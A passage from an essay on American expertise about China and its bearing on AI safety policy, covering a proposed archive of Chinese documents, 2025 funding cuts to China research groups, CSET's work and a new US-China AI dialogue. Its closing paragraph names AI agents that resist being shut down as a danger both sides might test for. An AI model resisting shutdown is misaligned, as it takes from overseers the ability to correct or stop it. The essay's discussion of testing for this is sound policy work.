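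Schneider and Prasad proposed a central, searchable repository of Chinese government documents, newspapers and books, with links between related texts. They also wanted a translation model trained for official Chinese, and guessed that projects like these would cost a few million dollars at most. General AI models have since made the translation tool less necessary. The repository looks more useful than it did in 2022, now that many government websites fail to load abroad. It would also make set phrases much easier to trace to their first appearance. But someone would have to keep adding documents after the first grant ran out, and the repository couldn't include internal debates.

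### Fewer specialists in the United States

Even the best repository is useful only if people read it. Schneider and Prasad estimated in 2022 that about 700 people outside the US government researched China for a living. They warned that some of their figures could be off by a factor of two, and their proposal is inconsistent about whether the 700 includes academics in other countries. Schneider thought think tanks and similar organisations had only about 25 full-time openings a year for people under 26.

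The field lost people and money in 2025, and *What Is the Purpose of ‘China-Watching’ in the United States Today?* attributes much of the damage to the Trump administration's policies. Radio Free Asia laid off all its staff and closed its Uyghur and Tibetan services. Freedom House suspended research for its China Dissent Monitor, and the Wilson Center, whose China programme hosted more than a dozen scholars a year, had to put its employees on leave. The State Department dismissed many China experts and cut its annual human rights report on the country by more than half.

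The essay is partly advocacy, since its author had just lost a job at China Digital Times because of the funding problems and calls on colleagues to resist the administration. It does cite news reports for the main cuts. It dates from late 2025, so it doesn't cover whether the losses continued or eased in 2026.

Few of these organisations worked mainly on AI, so the damage to research on Chinese AI safety is probably indirect. Observers will find it harder to learn what people in China say when they disagree with the government, including about AI. They may also have fewer colleagues who can explain how a ministry or province works. But some parts of the field have grown. Toner says that RAND now has a large programme on emerging technology and that another Washington think tank, CSIS, does more translation than before. AI tools also let small teams do more. For example, CSET used language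 models to analyse about 3,000 Chinese military contracts for AI. Research on Chinese technology could therefore expand while knowledge of China more broadly declines.

### Whether better information changes decisions

There is little evidence that better information about China has changed a decision on AI safety. The clearest examples are about competition, and they come from people who support the research. Schneider credits CSET with correcting the exaggerated spending figure. He also reports that congressional staff told him CSET's work had inspired two proposals, one on American technology leadership and one on translating open sources. But proposals may not become law, and staff may overstate the research's influence when they talk to someone who admires it.

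Toner says CSET worked closely with the Biden administration on controls on American investment abroad, and asked whether officials had the information they needed to enforce them. This shows that officials listened, but not what they would have done without the advice. It also shows that accurate information can lead to tighter restrictions as easily as to cooperation. Some of CSET's research may have made later work harder, if the Wall Street Journal's sources were right that it helped prompt China's restrictions on databases.

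The connection to safety is much weaker. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, after more than six years of unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua. Those talks may have given both governments ideas and contacts, but coming first doesn't prove that they caused the agreement. Sheehan argues that leaders who know nothing about the other country's safeguards will assume the worst. That is plausible, but learning more won't necessarily reassure them, because they may discover that the safeguards are weak.

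Before a session of the official dialogue, American officials could write down what they believe about Chinese testing for one specific danger, such as AI agents that resist being shut down. Afterwards, they could record what they had learned and whether it changed any decision. Even if these records stayed secret for years, they would be better evidence of the talks' value than another joint statement.
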